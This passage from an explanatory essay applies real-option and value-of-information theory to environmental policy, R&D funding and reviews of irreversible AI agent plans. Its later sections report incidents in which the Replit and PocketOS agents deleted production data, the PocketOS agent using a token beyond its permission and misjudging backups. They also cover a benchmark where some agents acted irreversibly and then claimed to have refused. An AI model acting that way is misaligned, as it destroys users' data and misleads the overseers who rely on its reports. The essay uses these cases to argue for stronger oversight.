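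Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, worked out when a government should adopt a permanent cut in emissions that imposes a sunk cost, if the social cost of pollution changes randomly. In the basic version, the government should wait until the social cost of pollution reaches a multiple of the ordinary cost-benefit threshold. This multiple has the same form as the firm's β/(β − 1) and also rises with volatility.

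Pindyck explained that the cost of equipment outweighs the harm from delay in his models because adopting the policy commits society to the whole sunk cost at once, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions. This is true of a single permanent cut, the policy he concentrated on. A government that can start with a cheap first step and add to it later risks much less money by acting early, so the result applies less to gradual policies.

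Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, concluded instead that the irreversibility of greenhouse gases has the stronger effect. They traced part of the difference to definitions. Kolstad had treated equipment as irreversible if it depreciates slowly, but they argued that the right test is whether society can convert it back into consumption. In their theoretical model, irreversibility in this sense had no effect on long-run emissions.

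For greenhouse gases, Kolstad and the Ulphs defined irreversibility only as the condition that emissions could not be negative. A gas can meet that definition and still disappear through natural decay, so Narain and Fisher also required that the stock hardly decay. They cited an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere for several thousand years. Under their stricter definition, the lasting stock favoured lower consumption and more investment in abatement.

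They also let the risk of a catastrophe rise with the amount of gas in the air. In their simulations, this weakened the effect of sunk equipment and strengthened the effect of the gases. The link between pollution and risk is essential. Pindyck cited a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe would end all welfare. In that model, people should pollute less if the probability of catastrophe rises steeply enough with pollution, but more now if the probability is the same whatever they do, since they may not get the chance later.

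Fisher and Narain reached opposite answers with different models, so the disagreement does not follow a division between research groups. Pindyck reported that in their 2003 two-period model, which used functions and parameters from DICE, they found the effect of sunk investment much larger than that of greenhouse gases. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because of the same tension.

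Pindyck concluded in 2006 that this question had no clear answer even for global warming, the problem economists had studied most, because each model needs strong simplifying assumptions. Technology can also change whether damage is irreversible. He thought negative emissions were hard to imagine in practice, but if society could remove carbon cheaply, it would have less reason to worry about emitting too much today.

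### Do people respond to the prospect of news?

Henry's result describes what a rational decision-maker should do. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested in a laboratory whether people behave that way. Students first chose a portfolio, which determined how much freedom they would have in a later investment decision. The experimenters looked at how the portfolio choice changed when students could expect more information before the investment decision.

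Subjects who expected more information chose less irreversible positions, as Henry predicted, and Rauchs and Willinger described the support for his result as strong. They also ran an experiment on the subjects' attitudes to risk, which was sensible because a cautious person may prefer a flexible position even without expecting new information.

*Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making*, a companion article from the same year, avoided specific assumptions about how people make decisions. Its results again matched the prediction, and were also compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility. People who expect news may therefore keep their options open without doing anything like the calculations in the valley example.

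The experiments are good evidence of the direction in which students in a laboratory respond to the prospect of better information. They are weaker evidence that people keep the right amount of flexibility, and they do not test cases where theory predicts the opposite response, such as a saver who should spend more because news is coming.

*Does timing matter?*, a later experiment by Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff, gave farmers repeated decisions about when to invest in an agricultural technology and when to abandon it. Neither the NPV rule nor real options theory explained their behaviour exactly, though there was some evidence that real options theory predicted it better. The farmers learned through repetition to take the value of waiting into account, but someone who faces an irreversible decision only once has no such chance to practise.

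## What if information comes only from acting, or delay closes the opportunity?

The farmers in that experiment learned the value of waiting by making the decision repeatedly. Arrow and Fisher assume that their planner can learn what the valley is worth while doing nothing, and can still develop it afterwards. Either assumption can fail. Sometimes a decision-maker can find out whether a step is worthwhile only by partly carrying it out, and sometimes a rival takes the opportunity first.

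### When only development brings news

In *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, Miller and Lad (1984) objected to the 1974 result because what a planner learns may depend on what the planner does. Freeman made the same point separately that year. Fisher and Hanemann called this "dependent learning", as opposed to the "independent learning" of the original model.

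Suppose the planner can discover whether the intact valley is worth 100 or 0 only by developing at least 4 per cent of it. Developing the whole valley is still worth 60. Leaving it intact is worth 50, because the planner then learns nothing. Developing 4 per cent is worth 0.04 × 60 + 0.96 × 72.5 = 72. A planner who considered only developing the whole valley or none of it would develop it all and get 12 less than by developing 4 per cent.

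The prospect of learning can also make the best first choice more irreversible, which is the opposite of the 1974 result. Suppose development yields 2 today instead of 15. A planner who expects to learn nothing should preserve the whole valley, for an expected value of 50. If developing 4 per cent of the valley would reveal the truth, the planner should develop that much, which raises the expected value to 71.5.

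How much to develop depends on how much a planner learns from each amount of development, which Fisher and Hanemann called the "information production function". Freeman assumed that any development reveals everything, so the smallest possible amount is enough. If instead the chance of learning the truth equals the fraction developed, and development pays 15 today, the planner should develop 72 per cent of the valley. That is worth 61.7, hardly more than developing all of it.

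Fisher and Hanemann accepted that a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they doubted that people often have to develop wild land to learn about it, since research on its species doesn't require clearing it. Graham-Tomasi added that people often learn more by conserving, which strengthens the original argument for conserving. In the PocketOS deletion, too, the agent could have checked what the volume held without deleting it.

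### What a trial is worth

The firm with the machine from the first section could wait for a similar product's sales abroad to show whether buyers want its own. Suppose it can also run a trial, making a small batch by hand and selling it over the next year at a net cost of 10. The trial shows for certain whether there is demand, and the firm then buys the machine only if there is. The table compares the choices when the news from abroad takes a year, takes four years or never comes:

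| News from abroad | Buy now | Wait | Trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 20 | 44.6 | 34.6 | Wait |
| In four years | 20 | 33.5 | 34.6 | Trial |
| Never | 20 | 18.2 | 34.6 | Trial |

If the same information will soon arrive for free, the trial wastes 10. In the last row, buying now is better than waiting, so a firm that compared only those two options would buy the machine and forgo 14.6.

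The trial also has to be accurate. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 20.4, almost the same as buying at once, because the firm would sometimes buy a machine it should have avoided and sometimes turn down one it should have bought.

### Paying for research in stages

Research projects are often a series of such trials. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyses a project whose owner pays for each stage in turn, can stop at any point, and benefits only after the last stage. Each stage brings the project closer to completion and gives the owner more information about what the result will be worth.

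One of their examples is a seismic test before drilling for oil. Suppose a well costs 100 and has a one-in-five chance of finding oil worth 300. Drilling straight away loses 40 on average. If a test costing 10 shows whether the oil is there, the company drills only when it is, and the plan is worth 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 on average. So it can be right to start a project even when committing in advance to finish it would be a mistake.

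Roberts and Weitzman turned this into a funding rule. Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ its expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The owner should continue if:

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Here Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over the cases where it is at least μ. With no uncertainty, the rule is simply that the benefit must cover the cost. If finishing would cost 100, the rule gives these minimum benefits:

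| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

If the standard deviation is above about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the owner should continue even if the expected benefit is negative. The owner would never receive a negative benefit, because they would stop first.

This differs from the rule that an irreversible project should be worth about twice its cost, because the information arrives in a different way. Uncertainty favors waiting in McDonald and Siegel's model because the firm learns by watching a price that changes whether or not it invests. Roberts and Weitzman's owner learns only by paying for the next stage, which makes uncertainty a reason to go ahead. Their model leaves out the option to pause and learn from other people's work, which would make waiting more attractive.

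The rule also assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost, so the standard deviation has halved when half the budget is spent. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly because it gives a simple formula, and noted that two economists had disagreed about whether uncertainty falls faster or slower than that. The formula doesn't fit a project whose main risk remains until the last stage, because the owner spends most of the money before learning much.

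### Changing emissions to learn about the climate

A government can also learn by changing something it already does. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, considered a policymaker who is unsure whether greenhouse gases or an outside cause, such as the sun, is warming the planet. They noted that most climatologists already blamed emissions, but asked what politicians who claimed to be undecided should do.

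In Van Wijnbergen and Willems's model, warming is proportional to emissions if greenhouse gases are the cause, and otherwise continues at a constant rate. At one level of emissions the two explanations predict the same warming, so temperature records cannot show which is right. They assumed that current emissions are at this level, because otherwise there would be less reason for doubt. Either raising or cutting emissions would make the predictions differ, though the effect on temperature would take about ten years to show. They cited a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when governments cut sulphur emissions despite an earlier debate over whether people had caused the acid in Norway's lakes. The acidity later fell, which largely settled the question.

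They argued that the government should cut emissions, because it could raise them again later but could not take gases back out of the air. In their equations, though, the irreversibility that matters is that burned fuel can't be replaced. Harm is proportional to total emissions, so past emissions don't affect how useful it is to learn that the gases are harmful. But they make it less useful to learn that the gases are harmless, because the government would then want to burn all the remaining fuel and would have less of it left.

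The conclusion is also less general than the subtitle of their paper, *Why Climate Skeptics should reduce Emissions*. They showed that a small cut is better than a small increase from the level a policymaker would choose without trying to learn, but did not compare the best cut with the best increase. Suppose the government thinks each explanation equally likely, random variation can add or remove up to half of the predicted warming, and the remaining fuel is 1 unit. If each unit emitted does harm of 5, the level chosen without trying to learn is 0.40, and the government should cut emissions to 0.26. If the harm is 8, that level is 0.25, and the best cut, to 0.14, is slightly worse than an increase to 0.43. This is because the benefit of emissions in their model is the logarithm of emissions, so a cut loses more benefit than an equal increase adds.

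This doesn't make raising emissions a good experiment in reality, where harm may grow faster than emissions. Scientists can also study the cause of warming without changing emissions; Fisher and Hanemann made a similar argument about species. In the model, though, an irreversible act can be informative, and the value of that information has to be weighed against the choices the act removes.

### When a rival can close the opportunity

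The machine firm's trial takes a year. Suppose a competitor might capture the market during that year, but only if the firm has not bought the machine. If the firm can learn demand only by selling, buying at once is better than the trial when the competitor's chance of capturing the market is above about one third.

The threat also changes what rivals do. Suppose several firms could build the widget factory, but the market has room for only one, and a lottery decides who builds if more than one tries at the same time. A firm with no rivals should wait, because waiting is worth 386 and building today is worth 300. If there are two firms and both wait, each can expect half of 386, or 193. Either could get 300 by building today while the other waits, so both try to build today and each can expect 150. Although each firm acts sensibly, together they lose 86, the whole Dixit–Pindyck option value.

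The more firms there are, the smaller each one's share of the value of waiting, so building today becomes worthwhile at a higher cost:

| Number of firms | Highest cost at which to build today | Factory value as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 938 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1,045 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 1.02 |

With ten firms, the investment threshold is almost the same as under the NPV rule. This result depends on the first factory keeping the other firms out. If rivals could still enter, a firm would have less reason to hurry.

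Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, showed that rivals can also make information harmful. Suppose two companies can develop a forest. Development pays 10 in the first period, then either pays 60 or loses 10 in the second, with equal chance. If one company develops in the first period and the other joins in the second, the first company gets 20 per cent of the second-period payoff and the latecomer gets 80 per cent.

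Without news, one company goes first and the other follows, and together they expect 10 + 25 = 35. If both will learn the outcome before the second period, each prefers to wait, because it expects 15 if both wait and only 11 if it goes first. They then develop only if the news is good, and together expect 30, which is 5 less than without news. A planner in charge of both companies would develop immediately whether or not news was coming, so the prospect of news would not lower the total.

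In Fujii and Ishikawa's model with a single planner, the Dixit–Pindyck value always equals the value of information to the whole decision. With two companies, the two values can differ. Both are −5 in the example, but if development pays 5 in the first period instead of 10, the information is worth 5 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. Without news, both companies would then wait and expect 25, less than the 30 they would get if a regulator made them choose between now and never. The QOV stays positive only if it is redefined, as Fujii and Ishikawa do, as the change in the payment needed to get the companies to develop today, so it no longer measures the value of information to someone who has not yet committed.

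So a regulator who publishes information about a shared resource cannot assume that it will help. The effect depends on whether it is better to go first or second. In the widget example the first firm takes everything, so rivals move too early, while in the forest example the latecomer gets the larger share, so they move too late.

### Deploying AI while it improves

A firm that wants to use AI faces both problems, since the systems keep improving while it waits and its competitors may not wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, built a two-period model of this choice. The firm's gain in each period is its own capability, meaning how well it can put AI to use, multiplied by the quality of the AI available. Capability starts at 0.8 and quality at 1. Full deployment has a sunk cost of 2, and next period's payoffs are multiplied by 0.95. The firm has three choices:

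- Deploy now. The firm earns 0.8 at once and its capability rises to 1.0, but the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI.
- Run a pilot. This costs 0.12 and earns nothing now, but capability rises to 1.2. The firm decides next period whether to deploy.
- Wait. The firm pays nothing, learns nothing about using AI, and decides next period.

A firm that waits should deploy next period only if the quality of AI has risen above 2.5. After a pilot, 1.67 is enough. Tewari calculated these values:

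| Average AI quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Faster expected progress can be a reason to commit later. If the installed system captures only a fifth of any improvement, raising next period's average quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now but 0.609 to the value of a pilot. On Tewari's figures, deploying now is best only if the system would capture at least 66 per cent of the improvement when that average is 1.4, 48 per cent when it is 1.8, and 73 per cent when it is 2.4.

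Tewari treats competition as a cost subtracted from the value of waiting and of piloting. In the fourth row, the pilot is better than deploying by 0.71, so the firm should deploy at once only if losing ground to competitors would cost more than a third of the price of deployment.

These figures come from a model. Tewari chose its inputs to illustrate the three outcomes and says they are not estimates. He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and discloses that it may hold investments affected by the subject. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a pilot costing 6 per cent of full deployment raises capability by half. Tewari notes that a polished demonstration is worth little if it teaches the firm nothing transferable.

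Unlike the machine firm's trial, the pilot in this model always succeeds and never reveals that AI is unsuitable for the work. The firm learns about the quality of AI whether it pilots or waits. A pilot that also tested whether AI suited the firm would be worth more than the table shows.

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, modelled the developers who release AI systems. A developer can make a cheap, reversible change, called a "patch", or an expensive change that is harder to reverse, called a "pivot", such as moving to a new base model. It has private information about the state of its technology and reputation, and controls how often it publishes test results. In the model's equilibrium, the developer patches when this state falls to a lower threshold, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and waits in between.

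Buhai also predicts that developers publish less just before a major release, and describes how researchers could check this from release notes and published evaluations. The theory is meant to explain a pattern of quiet periods, minor updates and occasional large changes, but it is not evidence that developers time their releases this way. It concerns commercial timing and does not address whether staged release makes a system safer. It also complicates the decision for a buyer waiting to learn more, because the seller decides when news arrives.

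### Comparing all the choices at once

An extra choice can change the value of the others. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, studied a firm that can build a small plant or a large one, such as a gas or a nuclear power station. They showed that valuing each project separately and choosing the one with the higher option value, as Dixit had proposed in 1993, is wrong whenever the small plant is sometimes the best choice.

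Suppose a small plant costs 100 and makes 1 unit a year, while a large one costs 500 and makes 2. The firm can build only one, and neither has running costs. The interest rate is 4 per cent, and the price has a volatility of 0.2 and no expected growth. On its own, the small plant is worth building once the price reaches 8, and the large one once it reaches 20. With both available, the firm should build the small plant if the price is between 8 and 11.3 and the large one if it is above 20.9. Between 11.3 and 20.9, it should wait to see which is better. At a price of 15, the small plant is worth 275, the large one 250, and waiting 294. If the small plant were the only option, the firm should build it at that price.

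Considering a trial can also change which choice is best. If the machine firm can learn about demand only by selling, buying now is better than waiting, but a limited trial is better than both. A firm that thought of the trial only after choosing between buying and waiting would already have bought the machine. Decision-makers should therefore compare acting, waiting and a limited trial together.

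## What price does this put on an irreversible AI-generated plan?

A reviewer judging a plan from an AI system can approve it, reject it or ask for a trial. In an invented example, an AI agent proposes to migrate a company's customer database to a new system and then delete the original. The reviewer thinks there is a 0.85 probability that the plan is sound, in which case the company gains 100. If the plan is flawed, some records are lost in the move and nobody notices until the original has been deleted. The company then loses 300, which we call L.

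Approving now is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 40, and rejecting is worth 0. A reviewer who compares only these two choices approves the plan.

### What a trial run is worth

The reviewer can also have the agent migrate a copy of the database first and check the result. Suppose this trial catches 80 per cent of flawed plans but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. There are four possible outcomes:

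| Plan | Trial result | Probability | Payoff if approved | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Passed | 0.765 | 100 | 76.5 |
| Flawed | Passed | 0.030 | −300 | −9 |
| Sound | Flagged | 0.085 | 100 | 8.5 |
| Flawed | Flagged | 0.120 | −300 | −36 |

Approving the plans that pass is worth 76.5 − 9 = 67.5. Approving the flagged plans would add 8.5 − 36 = −27.5, so the reviewer should reject them. Running the trial before deciding is therefore worth 67.5. Approving every plan is worth 40, so the QOV is 67.5 − 40 = 27.5, which is the loss the reviewer avoids by rejecting the flagged plans.

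It is also the most that waiting may cost, including the delay to the migration and the reviewer's time. If each day of delay costs 5, the trial can take at most five days.

As with the widget factory, the reviewer should compare the QOV with the cost of waiting, not with the NPV of 40. If the estimate they received already allows for a trial, a further charge would count the trial twice.

The QOV also depends on how accurate the trial is. A perfect trial would avoid the whole expected loss from a flawed plan, 0.15 × 300 = 45. The trial in the example avoids 80 per cent of that, or 36, but gives up 8.5 by rejecting some sound plans. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound plans, it would give up 25.5, and the QOV would fall to 10.5. If it wrongly flagged more than about 42 per cent, the QOV would be zero.

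About 41 per cent of the plans the trial flags are sound, so instead of rejecting a flagged plan outright, it is worth paying up to 41 for an engineer's inspection that settles whether the plan is sound.

### The reviewer's steps

To repeat this calculation for another plan, a reviewer needs to answer four questions:

1. What would it cost to undo the step if the plan turned out to be flawed?
2. What could the reviewer learn before the step, and how soon?
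3. Would any result change the decision?
4. What would waiting cost?

The undo cost comes first because if it is low, the other questions may not matter. Suppose the company has a working backup, so that a flawed migration would cost only 30 in lost work. Approving now is then worth 80.5. Even a flagged plan is worth approving, because it contributes 8.5 − 0.12 × 30 = 4.9. The trial therefore can't change the decision, and the QOV is zero.

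A reviewer should not rely on the agent for this figure. In 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The PocketOS agent made the opposite mistake and underestimated the damage. By its own account, it had not read Railway's documentation. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the documentation said wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

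Testing the backup is often the best first check. Suppose the backup has an even chance of working, so L is either 30 or 300, and the trial now costs 10. Approving now is worth 60.25 on average, and going straight to the trial is worth 61.55. If the reviewer can first test the backup at no cost, they can approve at once when it works, which is worth 80.5, and run the trial when it doesn't, which is worth 57.5, for an average of 69. Tewari proved a general version of this in his model of AI adoption, where spreading the possible outcomes more widely around the same average never changes the value of committing now but can raise the value of waiting or of a pilot.

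Undoing a step also means redoing whatever depends on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculated how many steps an agent must recheck when a random step of its plan breaks. In a ten-step plan, the average is 5.5 if each step depends on the one before, and 1 if the steps are independent. If the first step in the chain breaks, the agent has to recheck all ten.

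The reviewer can often lower the undo cost by changing the plan. In the example, the migration becomes irreversible only when the agent deletes the original. If the agent migrated the records but kept the original for a few months, a flaw would again cost only 30, and the plan would be worth 80.5 minus the cost of storage. This is better than even a free trial if storage costs less than 13. Keeping the original would not help if the purpose of the plan was to erase the data, for example at customers' request.

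An agent can look for such alternatives itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which studies whether language-model agents are safer if they can quit a task, instructs the agent to quit if every possible next action might cause harm, or if it needs more information to act safely. The agent is told to carry on if only one action is doubtful and others are definitely safe. An agent following this rule would not delete the database, but it could still migrate the records and keep the original.

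Any check also has to come before the irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, uses pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes one of the tasks wrong to carry out. In one example, the agent is asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, and should check that such a seat exists before cancelling. Some agents took the irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. A reviewer should therefore check both the log of the agent's actions and its final message, as the benchmark does, because each check catches failures that the other misses.

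To see whether a trial result could change the decision, the reviewer can work out the lowest probability of success at which a plan is worth approving. With L at 300, this break-even probability is 0.75. The probability that the plan is sound starts at 0.85, then rises to 0.96 if the plan passes the trial and falls to 0.41 if the trial flags it. The trial has value because a flag would lead the reviewer to reject a plan they would otherwise have approved.

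Tewari found the same condition for an agent deciding whether to measure the damage to a broken plan before choosing a response. If the agent is already confident that the damage is deep and replanning is better than giving up, it should replan without measuring. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies the same condition to questions an agent might ask a user.

### How the charge changes with the plan

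The table varies L and keeps everything else the same, with a free trial:

| Loss if flawed (L) | Approving now | Trial, then decide | QOV | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 0 | Approve |
| 100 | 70 | 73.5 | 3.5 | Trial |
| 300 | 40 | 67.5 | 27.5 | Trial |
| 567 | 0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | Trial |
| 1,000 | −65 | 46.5 | 46.5 | Trial |
| 3,000 | −365 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

When L is below about 71, even a flagged plan is worth approving, so the trial has no value. Above that, the QOV is 0.12L − 8.5. It rises with L because the trial catches flaws in 12 per cent of all plans, and it reaches 59.5 when L is about 567.

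At that point, approving now is worth nothing, and for any larger L a reviewer without a trial would reject the plan. The trial's value then comes only from letting through sound plans that the reviewer would otherwise have rejected. This value shrinks as L grows because 3 per cent of all plans are flawed but pass the trial. Above an L of 2,550, the reviewer should reject the plan even if it passes.

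A plan that would cause a loss of 3,000 therefore has a QOV of zero, the same as a plan with a working backup. The first plan is much more dangerous, but the reviewer can already see that it should not go ahead, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

The probability that the plan is sound has a similar effect. With L back at 300:

| Probability that the plan is sound | Approving now | QOV | Best choice |
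|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96 | 0 | Approve |
| 0.90 | 60 | 15 | Trial |
| 0.85 | 40 | 27.5 | Trial |
| 0.75 | 0 | 52.5 | Trial |
| 0.60 | −60 | 30 | Trial |
| 0.40 | −140 | 0 | Reject |

When the plan has a 0.99 probability of being sound, the QOV is zero, although the deletion is just as permanent. This is because flaws are so rare that most flags are false alarms, and a flagged plan still has a 0.93 probability of being sound. The trial is worth most when the reviewer is undecided between approving and rejecting. These results are only as reliable as the reviewer's probabilities, which are often doubtful.

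### A flat surcharge on irreversible steps

Estimating these inputs for every plan takes work, so some people recommend simpler rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions such as deleting files or sending emails "always warrant approval". Drawing on Dixit and Pindyck, Li argues that any irreversible choice calls for "a substantially elevated threshold for action".

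Suppose the reviewer applies a flat surcharge of 27.5, the correct charge for the original plan, to every plan with an irreversible step. The reviewer then runs a trial whenever it costs less than 27.5, and otherwise approves or rejects the plan on its expected value. The table compares this rule with the best choice:

| Plan | Correct charge | Cost of trial | Choice under the surcharge | Best choice | Loss |
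|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 27.5 | 10 | Trial | Trial | 0 |
| Working backup (L = 30) | 0 | 10 | Trial | Approve | 10 |
| 0.99 probability of being sound | 0 | 10 | Trial | Approve | 10 |
| L = 500 | 51.5 | 40 | Approve | Trial | 11.5 |
| L = 800 | 52.5 | 40 | Reject | Trial | 12.5 |
| L = 3,000 | 0 | 10 | Trial | Reject | 10 |

The surcharge is too high when the answer is already clear and too low when the reviewer is close to undecided. The losses in the table are for a reviewer who uses the trial result sensibly. One who rejected every flagged plan would lose another 4.9 on the plan with a backup and another 7.5 on the plan that is almost certainly sound.

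A fixed sum also doesn't scale with the size of the plan. If every payoff in the example were ten times larger, the correct charge would be 275. A rule that covers only irreversible steps would charge nothing for a step that can be undone at a cost of 200, although the correct charge is 15.5.

So Li's elevated threshold is right for the original plan but not for every irreversible plan. Li's example is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The trade is irreversible, but pausing before it helps only if the trader will learn something before the price moves.

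A fixed confidence threshold fails for a related reason. Suppose an agent may act without asking when it is at least 90 per cent confident. It would ask about the plan with a backup, where it is 85 per cent confident, although the answer could not matter. But it would go ahead at 95 per cent confidence with a plan that would lose 3,000 if flawed, even though that plan is worth 95 − 150 = −55 and running the trial first would be worth 55.5. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, a fixed threshold on probability is reliable only if the value of acting rises with that probability and the other features of the action stay the same or are properly averaged out.

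The advantage of a flat rule is that the reviewer does not need to know any of these numbers. If a trial costs 1 and L is unknown, always running the trial loses at most 1 per plan, provided the reviewer can judge the flagged plans sensibly, while never running it can lose as much as 58.5. The rule becomes expensive only if trials are expensive.

Irreversible steps also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that 0.8 per cent of tool calls (requests that an agent makes to another program) were irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval for each irreversible call would stop an agent about once in every 125 calls. The figure covers customers of one company's public API, and the share could be much higher in a business that mostly sends emails or makes payments.

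A flat rule also has to be enforced by something other than the agent. Financial Express quoted the PocketOS agent's later explanation, which cited an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git tracks changes to code, so the instruction did not strictly cover deleting a volume, though the agent acknowledged that doing so was far worse. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, and Railway's system accepted it for the deletion. A rule built into that system would have stopped the command however the agent interpreted its instructions.

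### When the reviewer's attention is the cost of waiting

Often an agent can learn more only by asking a person, and waiting mainly uses up that person's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents decide whether to ask using the same calculation as in the database example. The agent estimates how likely each of the user's possible goals is, considers the possible answers to a question, and asks it if the average improvement in its choice outweighs the burden of asking.

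A test of the method used a guessing game in which each question carries the same penalty, but naming the right animal earns 1 point and naming the right disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor earns 10. With the method, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped.

The table gives the average scores with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dong and colleagues tuned the simple rules separately for each cost, which is an advantage that a rule chosen in advance would not have:

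| Cost per question | Best simple rule | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90 per cent confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90 per cent confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50 per cent confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best simple rule changes with the cost of a question, so there is good reason not to fix one in advance. But the calculation did worse than the simple rules when that cost was high. With accurate probabilities, it would do at least as well on average as asking nothing, because the agent would ask only when it expected to gain. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

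Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested a flat rule with eight models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. They capped the number of questions an agent could ask in a customer-service task. They also measured the user's effort by charging 1 unit per question, plus up to 1 if it was hard to read and up to 1 if the agent could have avoided it. The table shows four of the methods, with reward and attention cost each on a scale from 0 to 100:

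| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Ask if the estimated information gain is high enough | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Cap of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Cap, with each question checked against a memory of earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The caps cut attention use by 36 to 73 per cent, while agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they earned without a limit. The method based on estimated information gain saved no attention. This only partly tests the theory, because that method measured how much an agent would learn about the user's needs, not how much its decision would improve. The result is still evidence that a crude rule can work better than a poorly estimated calculation.

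A cap on questions would be dangerous if it made an agent guess before an irreversible step. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by exempting confirmations that the customer-service rules required. A company could similarly limit optional questions but still require approval for deletions, which would leave the user more attention for the questions that matter.

Under the rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent may act on stored information only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and no greater than the cost of not acting. The probability of a loss above the limit must also be small enough. If these conditions fail, the agent can run further checks as long as their expected benefit exceeds their cost.

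Suppose the database reviewer sets a similar cap of a 5 per cent chance of a flawed deletion. The original plan exceeds the cap at 15 per cent, but it qualifies after passing the trial, which lowers the chance to 3.8 per cent. The cap is sometimes too strict. It would require a trial costing 10 for a plan with a 6 per cent chance of a flaw, even though the QOV is only 5. But the reviewer can apply the cap without knowing whether a flaw would cost 300 or 3,000, which may be harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

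All these methods consider one task at a time, but a person may supervise several agents at once. Suppose the trial in the database example costs 10 and takes up the reviewer's whole day, while three other plans wait for approval at a cost of 6 each. The total cost of the trial is then 28, which is more than the QOV of 27.5, so the reviewer should no longer run it. Approving the migration without the deletion would be better still, and it needs no trial.

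Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or ask a person for. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. If two agents can't continue without an answer, sharing the person adds a cost equal to the lower of their delay costs per period multiplied by the average wait. For example, if the delays cost 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2. Wang and colleagues call this added cost the "price of shared attention".

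They proved that no score calculated from each task alone can always put the questions in the right order. In their example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent but its agent probably won't find the answer. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A reviewer therefore can't order a queue of plans by their QOVs alone.

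Wang and colleagues proposed a policy that estimates these costs from pairs of tasks. In 864 simulated cases, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that no agent acts without the missing information, so it includes the reviewer's time but not the harm from an irreversible mistake.

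They also found that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent continues. An agent with nothing else to do should sometimes search before asking. In the database example, the agent could start the migration and immediately ask for permission to delete the original. The reviewer could check the plan while the agent copies the records, so the review would add little or no delay.

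## Can an AI system be designed to value open options itself?

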